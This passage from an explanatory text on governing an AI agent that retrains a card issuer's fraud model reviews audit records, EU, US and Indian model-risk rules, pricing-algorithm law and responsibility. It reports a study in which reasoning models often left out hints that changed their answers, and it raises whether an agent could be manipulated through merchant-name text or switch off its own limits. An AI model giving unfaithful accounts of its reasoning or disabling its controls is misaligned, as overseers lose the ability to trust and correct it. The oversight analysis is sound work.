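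Explanations can also leave out what influenced a model. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose more of what influenced them, but an investigator should still treat an explanation as a lead to check against the data.

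### The gaps in AutoLR's archive

NetEase's AutoLR shows how hard it is to reconstruct an agent's work. Zhang and colleagues examined several months of its logs, which held 4,250 records. Three were unreadable, and removing duplicates left 3,289. Of these, 1,586 were completed evaluations of a candidate, and the other 1,703 were baseline runs or experiments without a completed evaluation.

The missing information is a bigger problem than the duplicates. The archive records the source of the promotion threshold for 480 evaluations in the first feed and for none in the second. For about 70% of the completed evaluations, nobody can now show which threshold the software applied. Zhang and colleagues used a reference threshold instead, which allows a fair description of the candidates but can't establish whether a particular promotion followed the rules in force at the time.

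Records of the guardrail checks survive for only part of the first feed, and the second feed has no equivalent records. Zhang and colleagues sensibly do not treat a missing record as a pass. They do not calculate how often candidates fail, partly because one candidate can generate several retry records.

The most serious gap for an overseer is between the offline tests and the launches. No complete, unalterable link connects the archived candidates to the packages that engineers put into live tests, so Zhang and colleagues had to analyse the two sets of evidence separately. If the card issuer had the same gap, its investigator could identify Model 14 as the cause of the refusal but might never find the data used to train it.

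Few firms publish such an unflattering audit of their own system, so AutoLR's records may be no worse than average. The issuer can avoid the same gaps by giving each candidate an identifier before training, storing the pass mark in every test result, and rejecting any candidate whose record is incomplete.

It should also practise tracing decisions every quarter. Someone outside the fraud team should choose ten refused payments and ten rejected candidates at random and try to follow each one from outcome to cause and back. Even this small exercise would expose a gap like AutoLR's. If only 30% of evaluations had a threshold on record, the chance that ten chosen at random all had one would be less than 1 in 100,000.

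### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties, like its oversight duties, apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must help people identify when a system may create a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and monitor the system after release.

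Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Article 18 also requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation must describe the changes the provider makes during the system's life, including any planned in advance.

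The six-month legal minimum for keeping records is too short for many lenders. A borrower may default two years after the decision, when a firm that kept only the minimum could no longer reconstruct why it approved the loan. US lenders must generally keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. A firm should keep each decision record until the outcome is known and the customer can no longer challenge the decision.

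The Act also mainly covers how the high-risk system operates. A firm could keep complete logs of a credit model's decisions without recording the 50 candidates that an agent trained and dropped before choosing that model. The issuer's audit trail has to go beyond the Act's requirements to cover the agent's work.

### US guidance on model risk

US bank regulators judged records and tests of this kind against SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

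The full text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps the principle of effective challenge by independent experts and divides validation into three parts:

- Reviewers assess whether the design is sound, including the choice of data. At the card issuer, this is where someone should have asked what the agent had quarantined.
- They compare the model's output with real outcomes. The issuer can't do this properly for blocked payments without its random 1% release.
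- They monitor the model in use, as products, customers and markets change.

A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If a business need is urgent, the bank may use the model before validation, provided it tells the people concerned about the limitations and considers controls such as restricted use. The issuer's emergency rule for new fraud patterns follows similar reasoning.

The regulators also recommend naming the people responsible for each stage, keeping an inventory of models and documenting exceptions. Internal auditors check whether these arrangements work but don't repeat the validation. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A small bank therefore has some freedom in how it organises validation, but it still needs reviewers who are independent enough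 to be objective.

Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from this non-binding guidance, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads the bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. A bank that ignored the guidance and then lost money through an untested model would therefore find it hard to defend itself.

### A fraud model inside the guidance, updated by an agent outside it

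SR 26-2 covers the card issuer's fraud model but not the AI agent that updates it, because the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as new and quickly changing. The guidance probably doesn't cover the code that enforces the agent's limits either, because it excludes software that follows fixed rules and has no basis in statistical theory.

The guidance treats a developer's judgement as a source of risk and asks validators to examine the evidence from a model's development, so a bank should not validate the model and ignore whatever produced it. The agent does a developer's work when it chooses the training data for Model 14. A validator can therefore demand the quarantine list, the rejected candidates and the test history as evidence about the model, whatever the agent's status.

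It is harder this way to answer questions about the agent itself, such as which systems it can enter, whether text in a merchant's name could manipulate it, and whether it could switch off its own limits. For these questions, a bank can rely only on its general risk management. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

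A second difficulty is deciding when frequent updates require a new validation. If every weekly retraining counted as a new model, the issuer would have to validate about 50 models a year, but if none did, Model 60 could go live based on a review of Model 12. The guidance sets no fixed rule, but it lets the timing of validation depend on how often and how extensively a model changes. The issuer can reasonably validate the whole retraining procedure and its limits once, then repeat this when a change falls outside the approved list or exceeds the cumulative limit.

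It should also repeat the validation when the supplier replaces the language model behind the agent, because the fraud model then has, in effect, a new developer, even if its code hasn't changed.

Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share, such as common data or methods. Suppose the same agent maintains the issuer's fraud model, its credit-limit model and a model that predicts which customers will leave. If the agent quarantined the same hotel payments for all three, each validator would see only a small oddity, and nobody would notice the pattern across the models. The inventory should therefore list every model that each agent can change.

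An AI judge can find faults for people to consider, but it does not fill the validator's role because it has no standing in the organisation to insist on a change.

### What bank examiners may ask about the agent

In November 2026, the OCC addressed part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under a recent executive order, and focuses on generative and agentic systems. The framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

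The OCC's AI supervisory framework sets no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it indicates what examiners may look for. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, reports that examiners may pay closer attention to systems that release fraud holds, which lets suspicious payments go ahead. Examiners may also ask whether human reviewers have the capacity and authority to stop an action, since large numbers of approvals can make oversight ineffective.

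Examiners can place each use in one of four illustrative tiers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (Steptoe, 2026) lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, and the system's autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and origin. *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (Legal 500, 2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second.

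The card issuer's agent seems to fit best in the top tier, even though it does not decide on payments. It can put a new fraud model live without individual approval, which affects a million payments a day, and a refusal can do harm that nobody can reverse. The second tier would be easier to defend if a person had to approve every release. Steptoe makes the related point that a change in an agent's permissions can alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

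The OCC's considerations also include keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to the National Law Review. In Legal 500's account of the framework, a bank may respond to an error by identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and having someone independent verify that it has put things right. The replay in the hotel case produces the list of affected people that this process needs.

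Slightly earlier, on 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own framework for examining banks and other financial firms. Mondaq reports that the framework directs examiners to look for a responsible owner for each AI system and a current inventory of uses. For agents, examiners should evaluate permissions, human checkpoints, logging, and whether the firm can reverse an action and shut the agent down.

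National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* explains that this framework is also discretionary and that each state decides how much of it to adopt. Alabama plans to use it in scheduled examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*. A state-chartered issuer could therefore face these questions before its national competitors are examined under the OCC's version.

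### India's broader approach

On 3 December 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued its final guidance on model risk. Unlike SR 26-2, the guidance covers AI that generates content or acts on its own. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that such models need human oversight, output checks and measures to deal with unexplained variation. An Indian card issuer would therefore apply one set of principles to both the fraud model and the agent that updates it.

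The final version is looser than the draft on several points. The June draft, the RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), would have required firms to keep retired models in their inventories for at least ten years. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the RBI dropped this period and set no deadline for adopting the guidance. Senior managers may now approve high-risk models, which the draft had assigned to a board committee.

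The draft is still a useful template for the card issuer. It separates the roles of model owner, developer, validator and approver, and requires the validator to be independent of the model's development, ownership and use. It also calls for firms to log every change, version and approval, and to define in advance which changes are material and therefore restart validation and approval. That definition would settle when a weekly retraining needs a full review.

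According to the RBI, a firm that uses another company's model "remains accountable for its outcomes", even if the supplier won't disclose how the model works.

### Shared algorithms and personalised prices in US law

A pricing agent can change a firm's legal position by adding a data source. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Algorithms that reach high prices separately, as in the collusion experiments, may involve no agreement. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. That claim did not rest on the software sharing the hotels' confidential data.

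Sharing confidential data greatly increases the risk. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential lease information, and that the software used it to recommend rents to competing landlords.

Under the settlement the US Justice Department filed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

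The 12-month rule makes the age of training data a legal matter. An updating agent that optimized only for accuracy might shorten the delay, because newer data would give better predictions. A firm under such a rule needs code that enforces it and an audit trail that records the age and owner of all data used to train each model.

California and New York have gone further than federal law.

- **California.** Since January 2026, state law has expressly prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also makes it easier for a plaintiff to get a case past its first stage.
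- **New York, personalised prices.** Since November 2025, most businesses have had to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. The penalty is up to $1,000 for each violation. A federal judge had dismissed a challenge from the retail industry the month before.
- **New York, rents.** Since December 2025, landlords may not set rents with software that coordinates prices or lease terms among them.

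Suppose a shop's pricing model uses only stock levels and the time of day, and its agent then adds each customer's purchase history because this predicts sales. From that release on, the shop must display the New York notice, even though nobody decided to personalise prices. New inputs should therefore need approval for pricing models as well as fraud models, and the approver should ask a lawyer whether the input describes a person, who owns the data and who else uses the tool.

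The shop should also keep records of how it set its prices independently. If a competitor's prices move in step with its own, those records may be the best evidence that the two firms had no agreement.

### Whether anyone is fairly responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough, and neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned from new data.

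The hotel case fits this argument fairly well. No one at the card issuer chose to refuse Portuguese hotel payments. The engineers didn't know that a currency code would go missing, the head of fraud risk never saw the quarantine list, and the agent cannot owe a customer an apology or a refund.

In practice, people tend to find someone to blame anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the person blamed to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

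One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear power plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a control panel light had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. An audit trail can mislead an investigator in the same way if it records that someone ordered a rollback but not which version each server then ran.

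At the card issuer, the reviewer who approved November's batch of changes is the person most likely to be blamed, because the approval has a name and time on it and would be easy to find. But if the review screen didn't show the quarantined records, the reviewer had no way to catch the fault.

The reply to Matthias is that delegating is a decision, and whoever delegates is still answerable for the result. The head of fraud risk could have predicted that an agent with power over training data would sometimes remove the wrong records, though not the particular refusal in Lisbon. An employer answers for an employee's mistakes on similar grounds, without having foreseen each one.

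Courts and regulators mostly hold firms responsible for what their automated systems do. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC likewise holds that a bank generally remains accountable for the risks of an AI system it outsources.

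This settles who must pay the customer, but not whether any individual deserves blame. A firm can owe 720 people an explanation and compensation even if every employee acted reasonably. Keeping the two questions separate helps because staff who expect blame for every fault will report fewer faults.

Firm-level accountability also has a weakness, because if only the company answers for a change, nobody inside it may feel obliged to fix the quarantine rule. If the company names one executive for everything, that executive may just replace more junior staff as the crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they could not control. It is fair to hold a named owner answerable for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to make it differently. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest against firms that give an agent broad powers and keep poor records, because those firms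 create the responsibility gap themselves.

### A responsibility table

The card issuer should name one person for each row, with a deputy, before the agent starts work.

| Decision | Owner | Power the owner needs | What the owner answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Head of the card business | Set the value of a missed fraud and of a wrongful refusal | Whether the system strikes the right balance between them |
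| Limits | Head of fraud risk | Tighten or withdraw any of the agent's permissions at once | Harm from changes that stayed within the limits |
| Validation | Head of model validation, outside the fraud team | See all data and rejected candidates, and fail any candidate | Faults that a competent test would have found |
| Release | Head of fraud engineering | Delay or refuse any release, including a pre-authorised one | The right version on every server, with a complete record |
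| Stop | Duty manager | Freeze updates or order a rollback without asking anyone | Prompt action on an alarm, but not the fault that caused it |

The head of the card business is responsible for the objective because that person bears both the fraud losses and the sales lost through wrongful refusals. The head of fraud risk would have a reason to give too little weight to those lost sales.

In the hotel case, the head of fraud risk answers for the quarantine limit, which let the agent remove most of a small group of payments. The head of model validation should explain why nobody examined what was missing from the training data. The duty manager is not responsible if no alarm sounded, and neither is the reviewer who never saw the quarantine list. The issuer owes the customers a remedy, whatever it decides about its staff.

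The agent is not listed in the table because each row needs someone who can explain the decision to a customer or a regulator and change it next time. The agent can still recommend a limit, run a test or request a rollback. If an owner leaves and no deputy takes over, the agent's approval should lapse until the issuer fills the post. Each owner should sign their entry in advance, while they can still ask for more time or authority, or refuse.
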